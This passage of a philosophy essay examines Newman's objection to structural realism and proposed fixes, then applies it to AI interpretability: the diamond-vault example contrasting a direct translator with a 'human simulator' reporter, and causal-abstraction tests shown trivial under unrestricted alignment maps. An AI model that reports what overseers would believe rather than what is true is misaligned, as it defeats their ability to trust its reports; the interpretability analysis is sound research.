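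The position could end up weaker than van Fraassen's. Frigg and Votsis note that Zahar's idea of what is observable is very close to Russell's, on which we observe only our own perceptions, so that rabbits and chairs are unobservable. The theorem would then reduce everything a theory implies about rabbits to a condition on how many unobservable things there are, whereas van Fraassen believes what a well-supported theory implies about rabbits. Zahar says his argument does not commit him to any one account of observation, so he can avoid this result, but only by taking observation in a more ordinary sense.

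### Words we already understand

Pierre Cruse and David Papineau escape the comparison with van Fraassen by changing which terms we keep and which we replace. As Mark Newman explains, they follow David Lewis and keep every term we understood before the theory, observational or not, so "causes" may stay. Although "ether" refers to nothing, the Ramsey sentence of an ether theory may still be approximately true, and they hope this explains the theory's success.

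Since "causes" keeps its meaning, a list of pairs is no longer enough to make the Ramsey sentence true, and we can't establish its truth by counting objects. But in the case of the ether, much now depends on which words keep their meanings. We understood "elastic" and "solid" from springs and tables long before Fresnel. If we keep both words, the Ramsey sentence of his theory implies that an elastic solid fills all of space, which is false. If we replace them with variables, we keep what Maxwell kept, but we seem to have chosen the words by looking at what Maxwell did. According to Frigg and Votsis, Worrall now regards what scientists threw out in such revolutions as "metaphorical puff", perhaps useful for finding the theory but not part of its content, though this is easier to say about the ether now than it would have been in 1820.

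Mark Newman makes a similar point about inherited words in general. A later theory may take over "oxygen" as already understood, but not "caloric", the name of a fluid once thought to be heat. He asks how Cruse and Papineau could tell the two apart without hindsight. If they answer that "oxygen" refers to something and "caloric" doesn't, they face again the problem of reference they hoped to avoid, and he concludes that their view collapses into traditional realism. Even words that survive are a problem, since mass obeys different laws in Isaac Newton's physics and in Albert Einstein's, and the word arguably means something different in each.

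Cruse's later defence of mixed predicates draws the line more narrowly, at relations that we can observe in at least some cases. Frigg and Votsis report that this includes "larger than", even when we apply it to molecules, but excludes "has greater isospin than" (isospin is a property of particles in nuclear physics). Peter Ainsworth answered with a theorem like Ketland's. The Ramsey sentence is now true exactly when the theory has a model that gets right all the observable relations and the number of objects that stand in none of them. So we can learn that one molecule is larger than another, but nothing about isospin. Cruse doesn't think his defence rescues structural realism either, and Ladyman lists him among those who argue that Ramsey sentences don't help it.

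### Ladyman's turn to modal structure

In 1998 Ladyman distinguished two ways of reading Worrall. On the epistemic reading, unobservable objects have natures of their own, but we know only the relations between them. On the ontic reading, structure is what fundamentally exists. Ladyman argued for the ontic version, partly because he thought the epistemic one did little to solve the problem of the ether. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he explains that a Ramsey sentence refers to exactly the same entities as the original theory, but describes them instead of naming them. If the problem is that Fresnel and Maxwell disagreed about what exists, a new way of referring to it will not help.

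Ladyman holds that Newman's objection does not arise for the ontic version because that version does not define a relation as the set of its cases. Frigg and Votsis give Quine's standard example of why someone might reject that definition. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals, but having a heart and having a kidney are different properties.

For a time, Ladyman and Steven French also blamed the objection on writing theories as sentences. They preferred the "semantic view", on which a theory is a collection of mathematical models and a scientist claims that part of the world is isomorphic to one of them. The objection still applies, because unless the scientist specifies a relation, the claim is only that some relation gives that part of the world the right structure. This is a Ramsey sentence, and *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* suggests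 that the same is true of such claims in general. Ruyant notes that Ainsworth restated the objection for the semantic view and that French later accepted this.

So Ladyman's reply has to rest on modal structure, which he puts in place of the set of cases. Modal structure concerns what is necessary or possible, so it includes what would happen in circumstances that never arise as well as what actually happens. For example, Fresnel's equation implies that if the light had reached the glass at 60° rather than 45°, the glass would have reflected about 18% of it instead of 9%.

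In Ladyman's example, Newton used the tidal effect of gravity to explain why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. General relativity has replaced Newton's theory of gravity, but we still accept this explanation and its implications about what would have happened under other conditions. Ladyman thinks that structure of this kind survives, within a limited domain, when one theory replaces another.

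At first, modality seems to rule out gerrymandered relations. In the cloud-chamber example, five air molecules could stand in for the electrons, but the tracks would have formed even if those molecules had not existed. We expect a track to depend on the electron that made it.

Ontic structural realists disagree about whether there are objects at all. Eliminativists hold that there are only relations. Anjan Chakravartty objects that relations need things to relate. Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam hold, more moderately, that objects exist but all their properties are relations to other objects. Much of the motivation comes from quantum mechanics. Two electrons in the singlet state can have exactly the same properties, and even the same spatial state, though their spins are opposite in any given direction. Simon Saunders argues that this relation is enough to make them two distinct electrons,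 because nothing has a spin opposite to its own.

If the number of objects depends on the relations, an ontic structural realist can complain that Newman's proof picks pairs out of a collection of a certain size, when there is no collection until the relations exist. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Once a relation has given us two electrons, Newman's proof applies to them as it does to any other two objects. Ladyman still needs modality to justify saying that only a few sets of pairs are physical relations. He also needs it to distinguish a physical structure from a mathematical one, since van Fraassen objects that this difference disappears if structure is all there is.

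### The objection in possible worlds

Melia and Saatsi suggest blocking Newman's argument by adding law-like operators, such as "necessarily", to the Ramsey sentence. Logicians usually treat "necessarily" as "in every possible world", which here means every world that the laws of nature allow. Ruyant argues that we can therefore rewrite such operators as ordinary quantifiers over possible worlds, and that the same proof then applies.

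In the example of the five tracks, suppose it is a law that each track is produced by exactly one electron and that no electron produces two. If we replace "electron" and "produces" with variables, we need a set E and a relation P that fit the law in every possible world. We can choose them separately for each world. In a world with five tracks, E can contain any five unobservable objects, and P can pair each with one track. In a world with three tracks we choose three objects, and in a world with no tracks we leave E empty. These choices form a rule that assigns a set and a list of pairs to each world. If every such rule counts as a relation, the modal Ramsey sentence is true as long as each possible world has at least as many unobservable objects as tracks. Even "if there were no electrons, there would be no tracks" comes out true, because E is empty only where there are no tracks.

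Air molecules can therefore stand in for electrons again, although the tracks would have formed without them. We ruled them out by considering a world in which five particular molecules did not exist. But the law only requires that something play the electron's part in each world, and it need not be the same thing each time. A theory that also specified what depends on *this very object* would be harder to satisfy. But someone who doubts that there are individual objects, or thinks that relations determine which objects are which, can't easily insist on such a theory.

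Ruyant concludes that the modal Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory's empirical consequences hold in every possible world and those worlds contain enough objects. He calls this position modal empiricism. It is stronger than van Fraassen's empiricism because it includes what the glass would reflect at 60° even if nobody ever tilts it. Modality therefore adds content, but only about observable things. The theory's claims about relations among unobservable objects still only constrain how many such objects there are.

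Ladyman may not mind this much. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he credits Ronald Giere with suggesting that adding realism about modality to constructive empiricism yields a form of structural realism. Ruyant quotes Ladyman and Don Ross as saying that their view "ought to be understood as modal structural empiricism". They still call it realism because they think theories represent the modal structure of reality.

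### Which necessities survive

Ruyant's argument against that claim concerns theory change, the very problem that structural realism was meant to solve. Galileo's law is that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared. Modern physics keeps the law as a consequence of the Earth's mass and size, which could have been different. Let A be "someone drops an object", B "it accelerates at 9.8", and C "the Earth has its present mass and size, and we are on its surface". Writing □ for "it is necessary that", modern physics gives us (roughly, ignoring air resistance):

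□(C → (A → B))

This does not imply:

C → □(A → B)

C is true, but the Earth might have lost half its mass, and then A would not have led to B. So there was no necessary connection between A and B alone for Galileo to discover. The connection is necessary only given C, and it took a later theory to show that C mattered. Our own theories may likewise hold only under conditions that we cannot yet state. Ruyant concludes that the relations that survive are either not necessary or necessary only relative to our situation, and that neither kind belongs to the fundamental modal structure of the world.

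Ladyman and Ross allow that many sciences describe patterns that exist only at certain scales or in certain parts of the universe, and they expect only fundamental physics to give the modal structure of the whole universe. Ruyant replies that restricting an old law to the places where C holds doesn't make it necessary there, because C might have failed in those places too. His argument is strong against the claim that past theories captured fundamental necessities, but weaker against Ladyman's more cautious claim that explanations and counterfactuals survive within a limited domain, since engineers still use Galileo's law to work out what would happen if they dropped something. The counterfactuals that most clearly survive, though, concern things like falling stones and panes of glass, and a modal empiricist accepts those too.

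The general dilemma, as Ruyant puts it, is that structural realism becomes trivial or collapses into empiricism if we leave the relations unqualified, and stops being structural realism if we qualify them too strongly. Necessity is a qualification that goes beyond structure in Russell and M. H. A. Newman's sense. Two relations can hold in exactly the same cases, one by law and the other by accident, and isomorphism does not distinguish them. Ladyman can fairly answer that he never promised to use "structure" in Russell's sense. He is free to mean something richer by it, and Newman's theorem does not refute a claim about relations that he has restricted in advance.

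Ladyman then has to explain how we know which relations among unobservable objects hold by necessity. This is close to Newman's question about "important" relations. For observable things the answer is easy enough, since we can intervene and see what happens. For unobservable things we have to rely on the no-miracles argument, which infers that a relation holds from the success of a theory that mentions it. If that argument justifies belief in one particular relation rather than the countless others with the same pattern, it supports the ordinary realism that Worrall had hoped to improve on.

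## Restricting which relations count

Newman's proof counts every set of pairs as a relation, and he doubted that anyone could find a restriction that worked. Philosophers have since proposed several, and we can ask the same questions about each:

- Does it exclude gerrymandered relations?
- Can we state it without using knowledge that a structural realist says we lack?
- Does it leave a claim that could be false?

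Denying that a relation is just the set of its cases does not by itself answer Newman's objection. Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, point out that "is taller than" and "is neither shorter than nor the same height as" are arguably different relations, although they hold between the same pairs of people. If so, there are more relations than sets of pairs, which gives Newman more relations to choose from. His proof fails only if some sets of pairs correspond to no relation.

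### Founded relations

Carnap wanted to define every scientific concept by its form because he thought only form is objective. As Demopoulos and Friedman explain, he reasoned that each person has a different series of experiences, so people can't agree on what a name means by pointing to them, but they can agree on a description of structure. For example, he defined the visual field as the only class of sensations with five dimensions (two for position and three for colour).

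Recollected similarity, the basic relation of Carnap's system, has the same form as other relations, so he described it as the only *founded* relation with that form. By founded relations he meant "experienceable, 'natural' relations".

Carnap's restriction to founded relations, those that can be experienced, excludes gerrymandered relations, since nobody experiences a relation that we made by shuffling a list. The claim that exactly one founded relation has the right form could also be false, because there might be none or several. But if foundedness is an ordinary empirical notion, Carnap's definitions are no longer purely formal. He therefore suggested that foundedness might be a basic concept of logic, since it is so general.

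According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the logic of the *Aufbau* has variables for properties and relations of individuals, for properties and relations of those, and so on. A predicate of relations, such as "founded", therefore fits the notation. Bueno and Meier argue that "object" is just as general, and arguably not a logical notion. They add that logical notions hold universally, so a logical notion of foundedness could not rule anything out.

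We can state the difficulty exactly using a test proposed by the logician Alfred Tarski, on which a notion is logical only if it still applies after we rearrange the objects in any way. "Is a ring" passes, since a rearranged ring is still a ring. Four objects have three ring-shaped relations, and we can turn any of them into any other by rearranging the objects. If foundedness were logical in this sense, it would apply to all three rings or to none, so "the only founded ring" would never describe anything.

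*Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics* defends Carnap by arguing that foundedness can legitimately be called both logical and metaphysical. That may be right if "logical" means only that the notion applies to every subject matter. But such a notion can still distinguish two relations with the same structure, as Carnap needed foundedness to do. The paper also argues, from David Lewis's correspondence, that Lewis considered Carnap a metaphysician in the *Aufbau*, because founded relations resemble Lewis's natural properties.

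### Carnap sentences

By the late 1950s Carnap had an approach that doesn't restrict the relations. He took the Ramsey sentence to give a theory's factual content. He treated the conditional "if the Ramsey sentence is true, the theory is true", which philosophers call the Carnap sentence, as a convention about words, whereas Zahar calls it metaphysical. For the five tracks in the cloud chamber, the Carnap sentence is roughly "If some set and some relation fit the tracks as the theory requires, then the electrons and the relation 'produces' fit them that way."

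Michael Friedman, who together with Demopoulos had pressed Newman's objection, later defended Carnap's view against it in *Carnap on Theoretical Terms* (2009) and *Carnap's Philosophical Neutrality Between Realism and Instrumentalism* (2012). He argues that, for Carnap, a theory has no factual content beyond what it implies about observation, so its Ramsey sentence loses none of that content. Carnap let the variables in the Ramsey sentence range over mathematical objects. He took a point of space-time to be four real numbers, and the electromagnetic field to be a function that assigns numbers to such points. A physical theory then amounts to the claim that observable events fit into a mathematical structure of a certain kind.

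Friedman also distinguishes Carnap from van Fraassen, who allows us to doubt that an empirically adequate theory is true. Carnap leaves no room for this doubt, because on his view theoretical terms refer to whatever satisfies the Ramsey sentence, so the theory is true if its Ramsey sentence is true.

Carnap kept the theoretical words partly for convenience, since a Ramsey sentence for "this object has a mass of five grams" would be immensely long. He also agreed with the philosopher Carl Hempel that a list of a theory's observational consequences loses some of the links the theory makes between observations. When an object attracts iron filings, for example, we infer, without certainty, that it is magnetic, and then predict that moving it will induce a current in a wire. Friedman says that the Ramsey sentence, unlike the list, preserves this link.

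This is a good defence of Carnap, but it doesn't help a structural realist. It accepts that a Ramsey sentence doesn't specify which unobservable things exist, and denies that we should want it to. Demopoulos objects that such a sentence is "almost analytic", since it follows from its observational consequences and an assumption about how many things there are. Friedman answers that this objection relies on a realist view of what a theory's content should be. *Structural realism without metaphysics* takes a position between the two, and attributes an unorthodox structural realism to Carnap.

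Carnap also used David Hilbert's ε-operator to define theoretical terms explicitly. The operator turns a description into a name for something that fits it, without settling which thing. Gogianu, in *Carnap Sentences and the Newman Problem*, gives the example of a name for one of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. We know it refers to one of them, but can't say whether it refers to 1. Gogianu thinks the operator removes much of Newman's problem because it selects only things that satisfy the theory, although it doesn't determine which ones.

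The operator seems to select a relation without restricting which relations qualify. If there are exactly five unobservable objects, 120 relations can serve as the referent of "produces", and the operator selects one of them. Newman objected that there is always such a relation to select. If the five objects are air molecules, the word "electron" will refer to air molecules.

In 1970 Lewis proposed that theoretical words refer to the only things that fit the theory. He thought it "reasonable to hope" that only one set of things would fit a good theory. But if every set of pairs is a relation, this will almost never happen. Swapping two of the five objects in any relation that serves as "produces" gives a relation that serves just as well. Lewis therefore needed to restrict which relations count, and he proposed a restriction in the 1980s in reply to Putnam.

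### Putnam's argument and Lewis's natural properties

Putnam meant his model-theoretic argument to show that an ideal theory can't be false. In outline:

1. Take an ideal theory, which is consistent, is right about everything observable, and is as simple and elegant as we could wish.
2. Since the theory is consistent, it has a model. Choose one with as many objects as there are in the world.
3. Pair the model's objects one to one with the objects in the world, so that observable things go to observable things with the same observable properties.
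4. Let each word refer to whatever the pairing gives it. If "electron" applies to certain objects in the model, let it apply to their partners in the world.
5. On this interpretation, every sentence of the theory is true.
6. So the theory can be false only if something makes this interpretation the wrong one.

Putnam thought that nothing could. Newman carried a structure across a pairing to find a relation for a variable to stand for, and Putnam did the same to find something for a word to refer to, although, as with Demopoulos and Friedman's result, a suitable model may not exist. Newman's argument is a problem only for people who say we know nothing but structure, but Putnam's is a problem for anyone who thinks "electron" refers to electrons, because they must explain why it doesn't refer to something else that also makes the theory true.

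A natural explanation is that "electron" refers to the things that cause tracks in cloud chambers, and air molecules in the next room don't cause them. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". The explanation adds the sentence "'Electron' refers to the things that cause these tracks" to the theory, and the same argument applies to the enlarged theory. If "cause" stands for a list that pairs each of five molecules with a track, the new sentence is true of the molecules too.

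Lewis answered that Putnam had mistaken a condition on interpretations for another sentence to interpret. The condition is that "electron" must refer to what *actually* causes the tracks. An interpretation that assigns the word to air molecules violates this condition, even if it also reinterprets "cause" so that our sentence about causes is true. We need words to state the condition, but it can hold whether or not anybody states it.

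This seems right. Putnam can still ask what makes the causal condition the one that governs our words, but any account of reference has to use words, so that is no special defect in Lewis's. Lewis preferred a condition based on natural properties. On his view, a few properties and relations, such as mass and charge, mark real similarities between things. The longer the definition another property or relation needs in terms of these, the less natural it is. When several interpretations fit what we say equally well, the right one is the one that assigns our words the more natural properties. "Electron" then refers to particles with a certain mass and charge, rather than to five molecules that have nothing else in common.

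Friedman notes that Lewis saw Newman's argument as anticipating Putnam's and gave the same answer to both. In the cloud-chamber example, we would read the Ramsey sentence as claiming that some natural set and some natural relation fit the tracks. A list of molecules and tracks would no longer make it true, so the claim could be false even if the world contains far more than five unobservable objects.

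Stathis Psillos argues that a structural realist can't restrict the relations to natural ones, because if we begin with structure, we can't tell whether the relation we are studying is natural, and to specify the natural ones we have to know something other than structure. Neil Dewar, in *Ramsey equivalence*, finds this unconvincing. In mathematics we know a group (a set with an operation, such as addition, that obeys certain rules) only by its structure. But part of what we know is that one set of triples is special, the set that records which element we get when we combine two others. Dewar therefore thinks there can be no structure unless some sets are special.

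Dewar's example shows that a structural realist can believe that some relations are special without knowing which. The claim "some natural relation has structure W" doesn't identify the relation, but the word "natural" has to keep its meaning. If we replace it with a variable, as we replaced "electron", we claim only that there is a special class of relations and that one of its members has structure W. This is true of any collection of the right size, because we can let the class contain whatever relation Newman's proof gives us. A mathematician doesn't have this difficulty because a group's operation is special by stipulation, but we don't stipulate that a relation between unobservable things is natural.

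In the 2006 paper that defended keeping some mixed predicates, Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi raise a different objection. Scientists sometimes find that a property they thought natural is really a mixture, as when jade turned out to be two different minerals. If the Ramsey sentence of an old theory requires a natural property where there is only a mixture, it is false, however much of the theory survives. Structural realists answer the pessimistic meta-induction by saying that later theories preserve the Ramsey sentences of earlier ones, so they would lose much of that answer. Lewis can reply that naturalness comes in degrees and that a fairly natural property may be enough, but then the claim is vague unless he specifies how natural the property must be.

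### "It is a law that"

Melia and Saatsi also consider a restriction to qualitative properties, which concern what things are like. This excludes "being identical to a, b or c", but they concede that the restriction excludes very little in a world without symmetries. They suggest adding what a Ramsey sentence leaves out, namely which properties depend on others, go together by law, or explain others.

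One way to do this is to use an operator such as "it is a law that". Instead of "there is a property that exactly the G things have", we would write:

there is a property X such that it is a law that exactly the G things have X

An earlier draft of *Ramsey equivalence*, building on work by Zanja Yudell, proves that this isn't enough. If we put the operator directly after the variables in a theory's Ramsey sentence, the resulting sentence is true whenever each possible world matches some model of the theory in its number of objects and in everything described by the terms we left unreplaced.

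This is because, as Ruyant explained, if any rule that assigns a set of objects to each world counts as a property, we can choose a set separately for each world, even though "there is a property X" comes before "it is a law that".

The draft therefore also restricts the rules, counting only those definable from a given list of properties. It claims that this still excludes some rules when no possible world has a symmetry. Its example, put in terms of colours, has one world containing a red object and a blue one, and another containing a red object, a blue one and one that is neither. The draft argues that no definition picks out the red object in the first world and the blue object in the second, but this one does: "x is red and everything is red or blue, or x is blue and something is neither."

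The example would work if the two worlds were exact duplicates. The restriction excludes nothing if no two possible worlds are exact duplicates, none has symmetries, and definitions can be any length, because we can then define every rule. If we limit the length of definitions, the restriction excludes a great deal, but it is hard to see why the limits of our language should decide which properties exist.

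Melia and Saatsi mention another option, adding words for relations between properties, as in "there is a property of the causes of the tracks that *explains* why all the tracks bend to the left". If "explains" keeps its usual meaning, we can't make this true by listing objects, because a list of five air molecules explains nothing about tracks. Choosing a set for each possible world doesn't help either, since a property can accompany something in every possible world without explaining it. The claim could be false, and its truth depends on more than what we can observe and how many objects there are. But we then have to understand what it is for an unobservable property to explain something, and have reasons to think that it does.

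### Relations we can detect

Bueno and Meier return to Carnap's founded relations but treat them as empirical. A relation counts if we can experience it, directly or with instruments. This excludes purely mathematical relations, because they have no place in space and time and no effects.

Their example is a theory of collisions. A model of it consists of a set of particles, an instant before the collision and one after, each particle's mass, and its velocity at each instant. They argue that the theory is not trivial, because we have stated that its objects are particles and a suitable structure of particles may not exist.

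However, it isn't enough to say what the objects are. The law of the theory is that the total of mass times velocity is the same before and after a collision. Suppose one ball slows from 3 metres per second to 1, and another, which was at rest, moves off in the same direction at 4. If "mass" can be any assignment of positive numbers, we can give the first ball a mass of 2 and the second a mass of 1. The total is then 6 both times, whatever the balls weigh. If mass is what we measure on a scale, the law could fail. The theory has content because "velocity" and "mass" keep their meanings, so we are making a claim about given relations.

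Bueno and Meier accept that their view is no longer purely structural, and deny that any serious view of scientific theories ever was. They use founded relations to separate several positions, according to what counts as experience:

- A constructive empiricist counts only relations that we can observe with the naked eye.
- A broader empiricist adds relations that we observe with instruments, provided the instruments meet conditions similar to those for ordinary observation.
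- A realist adds any relation that instruments can detect, even if detecting it is not much like observing it.

The constructive empiricist can say that one track in a cloud chamber is longer than another, but does not count the relation "produces". The realist can say that the chamber detects particles producing tracks. Both can make claims that might be false. But the constructive empiricist's claims are all about observable things, and Newman's objection does not threaten those if we keep the observational terms. The objection concerns the realist's further claims, where "detect" needs an explanation. We see only a track in the chamber, so to say that we have detected an electron producing it, we must already understand what it would be for something we can't see to produce a track.

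David Chalmers makes a related proposal, which Bueno and Meier discuss. He thinks Newman's problem defeats the idea that we could work out all truths from truths stated in logical vocabulary alone, but not the idea that we could do so if that vocabulary also included a few words for basic relations. Chalmers is open about adding these words, and the remaining question is how we come to understand them.

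### Dewar's argument from equivalence

Dewar argues that even if structural realists may restrict the relations, the Ramsey sentence still fails to express a theory's structure. If it did, two theories would have the same structure exactly when their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent. We can therefore judge a restriction by which theories it treats as equivalent.

If any relation counts, far too many theories come out equivalent. For example, replacing "charged" with a variable turns "everything is charged" into "there is a set that everything belongs to", and "nothing is charged" into "there is a set that nothing belongs to". Both results are true of any collection, so the two theories come out equivalent.

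If the variables range over a list of special sets, too few theories count as equivalent, as the example of "something is charged" and "something is not neutral" showed. Dewar holds that a structural realist should count theories as equivalent when each can define the other's terms and the two sets of definitions undo each other. A defender of natural properties might answer that the charge and neutrality theories differ, because one treats charge as natural and the other neutrality. But then a theory's structure depends on which properties are fundamental, and structural realists wanted to avoid such commitments because later theories tend to overturn them.

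If we add to the list every set that we can define from those on it, the problem is again that too many theories are equivalent. Compare these two, where every term is theoretical:

- Everything is heavy or not heavy.
- Everything charged is heavy.

The theory "everything is heavy or not heavy" is true whatever the world is like, but the theory "everything charged is heavy" is not. The Ramsey sentence of the second theory is "there are sets X and Y such that everything in X is in Y". This is always true, because X and Y can be the same set. The first theory's Ramsey sentence is also always true, so the two Ramsey sentences are equivalent. We can also translate each theory into the other. If we read both "charged" and "heavy" in the second theory as "heavy" in the first, it becomes "everything heavy is heavy". If we read "heavy" in the first as "charged" in the second, it becomes "everything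 is charged or not charged". But the translations don't undo each other, because translating the second theory's "heavy" into the first theory and back again gives "charged".

Dewar proves that any more generous list has the same problem. A less generous one will usually be too strict unless it rules out certain awkward cases, and he doubts that we could rule those out without adding all the definable sets. The restriction can't easily be adjusted to avoid both faults, because the Ramsey sentence doesn't record whether translations undo each other.

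A determined structuralist could accept that "everything charged is heavy" may be uninformative if "charged" and "heavy" get their meaning only from that sentence. But few physicists would agree that the claim is uninformative, and a structural realist is supposed to describe what physicists have found out.

Dewar concludes that we should say when two theories have the same structure, rather than look for a sentence that contains a theory's structure. He suggests that two theories have the same structure when we can translate each into the other in the right way, perhaps with a fixed translation for the observational words. This avoids the bad verdicts, but it only compares theories with one another, so we would still need to say what it is for the world to have a theory's structure.

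### What the restrictions add

In 2009 Peter Ainsworth surveyed replies to Newman's objection, including several that privilege some relations or structures, and concluded that none is adequate. He rejected Votsis's claim that structural knowledge is important because we get it by observation, arguing that if somebody discovered by observation that eggs are eggs, this would be no more important than any other identity. Bueno and Meier object that he overlooks how much empirical structures depend on the way the world is. Their objection is right for claims about given relations, but not for the claim that *some* relation has a certain structure, where Ainsworth is right.

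His verdict holds for any restriction offered in defense of the view that we know only structure. Suppose that if one relation counts, so does every relation with the same structure. Then whether a collection has a relation that counts and has structure W depends only on W and on how many objects there are, as in Newman's result. To avoid this, a restriction must count one relation and exclude another with the same structure, so it must use some feature of relations other than their structure.

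Carnap restricts the relations that count to founded ones, which we can experience. On Bueno and Meier's realist reading, founded relations are those we can detect. Lewis appeals to natural properties, which differ from other properties whether or not anyone recognises the difference. Melia and Saatsi appeal to some properties explaining others. The operator "it is a law that" adds claims about what we would observe in other circumstances, but it is not enough by itself to pick out the relations that count.

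Restricting the relations to definable ones brings in the vocabulary used to define them. Using only logic and identity, without names for objects, we can define just four two-place relations on a collection of two or more things: one that always holds, one that never holds, identity and difference. Defining any others requires words that we already understand.

Of these additions, naturalness is probably the easiest for a structural realist to accept. A realist can say that some natural relation orders the causes of notes in the same way that we hear the notes ordered, without claiming to know which relation it is. This is close to what Russell said about pitch. But the realist needs a reason to think such a relation exists. We can't inspect the causes, so the reason will usually be that a natural relation would explain why we hear the notes in that order, whereas a list of pairs would explain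 nothing. This reason applies both "explains" and "natural" to things that nobody perceives.

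## A concept translator with no limit on the mapping

Russell could not inspect the causes of his percepts, but someone who wants to translate a neural network's activations into human concepts can inspect the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that often only computing resources limit what we can observe or change in an artificial network. Even so, the person translating may end up making an existence claim of the kind that Newman showed to be trivial. "Some function of the activations gives the concept 'the diamond is in the vault'" is such a claim if any function is allowed.

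Suppose one layer of the system guarding the diamond has two units, and consider four situations with invented activations. After the network has run, we flip a coin for each situation and write down the result.

| Situation | Activations | Diamond in the vault? | Camera shows a diamond? | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | (0.2, 1.1) | yes | yes | heads |
| A thief takes the diamond | (0.9, 0.3) | no | no | heads |
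| A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera | (0.7, 1.4) | no | yes | tails |
| The camera breaks down | (0.1, 0.5) | yes | no | heads |

Each situation has its own pair of activations, so for every column we can define a function that looks up the pair in the table and returns the entry in that column. One function returns whether the diamond is in the vault, so for these four situations it is the direct translator that Christiano and colleagues hope for. Another returns whether the camera shows a diamond, which is how their human simulator would answer. A third returns the result of the coin flip, although nothing in the network depends on our coin.

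There are 16 ways to fill in a column with two possible entries, and some function of the activations matches each of them. So when we learn that there is a function for "the diamond is in the vault", we learn only that the network has different activations for situations that need different answers. If the broken camera produced the same activations as when nothing happens, (0.2, 1.1), no function could return the right answer about the camera in both cases. The condition that the activations differ corresponds to Newman's requirement that there be enough objects.

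Requiring the translated concepts to stand in the right relations to one another doesn't help. In the table, whenever the diamond is gone but the camera shows one, a thief has tampered with the camera. The functions copy the columns, so they satisfy this rule and every other rule the columns satisfy. A fifth situation could show that a particular function is wrong, but if its activations differ from those of the other four, some other function will fit all five.

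### Rocks and walls that compute

Philosophers of mind met the same difficulty when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. As Geiger and colleagues recount, early answers, such as Putnam's in 1967, required a mapping from the object's states to the states of a computation, under which changes in the object match the computation's steps. Putnam later argued, in *Representation and Reality* (1988), that on such a view every ordinary physical object carries out every computation with finitely many states. Suppose a computation alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through four physical states in four seconds without repeating one. We can let A be "the first or third physical state" and B "the second or fourth". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B. John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in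 the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

David Chalmers replied that such mappings cover only what the object happened to do. A computer that runs a program would also have followed the program if it had been in a different state. He also required that the object have a separate part for each component of the computation's state, and that these parts affect one another as the computation specifies. The rock fails this test, since we have no reason to think it would have gone from A to B if it had started differently. We can test a neural network by changing one part and running the rest.

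### Swapping activations

Causal abstraction is a theory of what such a test should establish. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

Suppose the task is to decide, given four items, whether "Do the first two match?" and "Do the last two match?" have the same answer. One algorithm stores both answers as variables and compares them. Given the items *a, a, b, c*, it stores "yes" and "no" and returns "false". If we replace the first variable with its value for the items *d, e, f, f*, which is "no", the two variables agree and the algorithm returns "true".

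If a network implements this algorithm, some part of its activations should encode whether the first two items match. When we take that part from the run on *d, e, f, f* and put it into the run on *a, a, b, c*, the network's answer should also change to "true". Researchers call this an interchange intervention. They usually don't assume that each variable has units of its own, so they use an alignment map, which re-describes a layer's activations as the same number of new quantities, and which we can reverse. They then:

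1. run the network on both inputs and apply the alignment map to the layer's activations;
2. replace the quantities assigned to the variable in one run with those from the other;
3. reverse the alignment map and let the network finish.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, on examples held back from training, after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. In distributed alignment search, researchers train the alignment map on many swaps to maximize this share. They take high accuracy as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

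### Sutter and colleagues' theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this evidence is worthless if we allow any alignment map at all. They make five assumptions:

- We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some pattern of activations makes the network give that answer.
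- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit in every layer left over.
- The network solves the task.

Their Theorem 1 states that any algorithm for the task is then an abstraction of the network, meaning that some alignment map makes the result of every interchange intervention match the algorithm's.

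The assumptions are mild for language models. We can number all finite strings of text. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights almost surely gives different activations to different inputs, if it calculates with exact real numbers. The third assumption can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be too narrow for every word in a large vocabulary to be the top prediction for some input, but they cite evidence that this seldom matters in practice.

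Suppose a layer should contain the variable "the first two items match". The proof numbers all the activation patterns that the layer produces, including those that arise after swaps in earlier layers. The alignment map turns pattern number 7 into (7, 7, …, 7), pattern number 12 into (12, 12, …, 12), and so on, and we assign the first coordinate to the variable. Since different inputs give different activations, we can identify the input from the number 7 and work out whether its first two items match. So the first coordinate determines the variable's value, just as the activations determined the coin in the table.

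Suppose we now take the first quantity from run 12 and put it into run 7, which gives (12, 7, …, 7). No run of the network produces this row, so we are still free to choose which activation pattern the alignment map turns into it. From the row, we know which two inputs were involved, so we can work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap. By the third assumption, some activation pattern makes the network give that answer, and we let the alignment map turn that pattern into (12, 7, …, 7). When we reverse the map after the swap, the rest of the network receives the chosen pattern and gives the algorithm's answer.

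Each possible swap needs a different pattern, and there are always enough patterns. A network's output changes continuously, so if one pattern clearly leads to an answer, all patterns very close to it do too. There are uncountably many of these nearby patterns but only countably many swaps. Finally, we pair off the remaining patterns so that the alignment map is reversible everywhere.

Sutter and colleagues describe this as "a form of extreme overfitting". To choose the pattern for (12, 7, …, 7), we had to run the algorithm ourselves, and we then built its answer into the alignment map. The network only had to turn that pattern into the answer we had chosen it to produce.

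### What training finds

A map that exists may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps of three kinds:

- An identity map leaves the activations as they are, and the researchers search for the units that best match each variable.
- A linear map is a rotation of the activations, possibly with a reflection. It can find a variable that is spread over many units, provided that it lies along fixed directions.
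- A non-linear map is itself a small neural network, a reversible residual network, whose size the researchers can vary.

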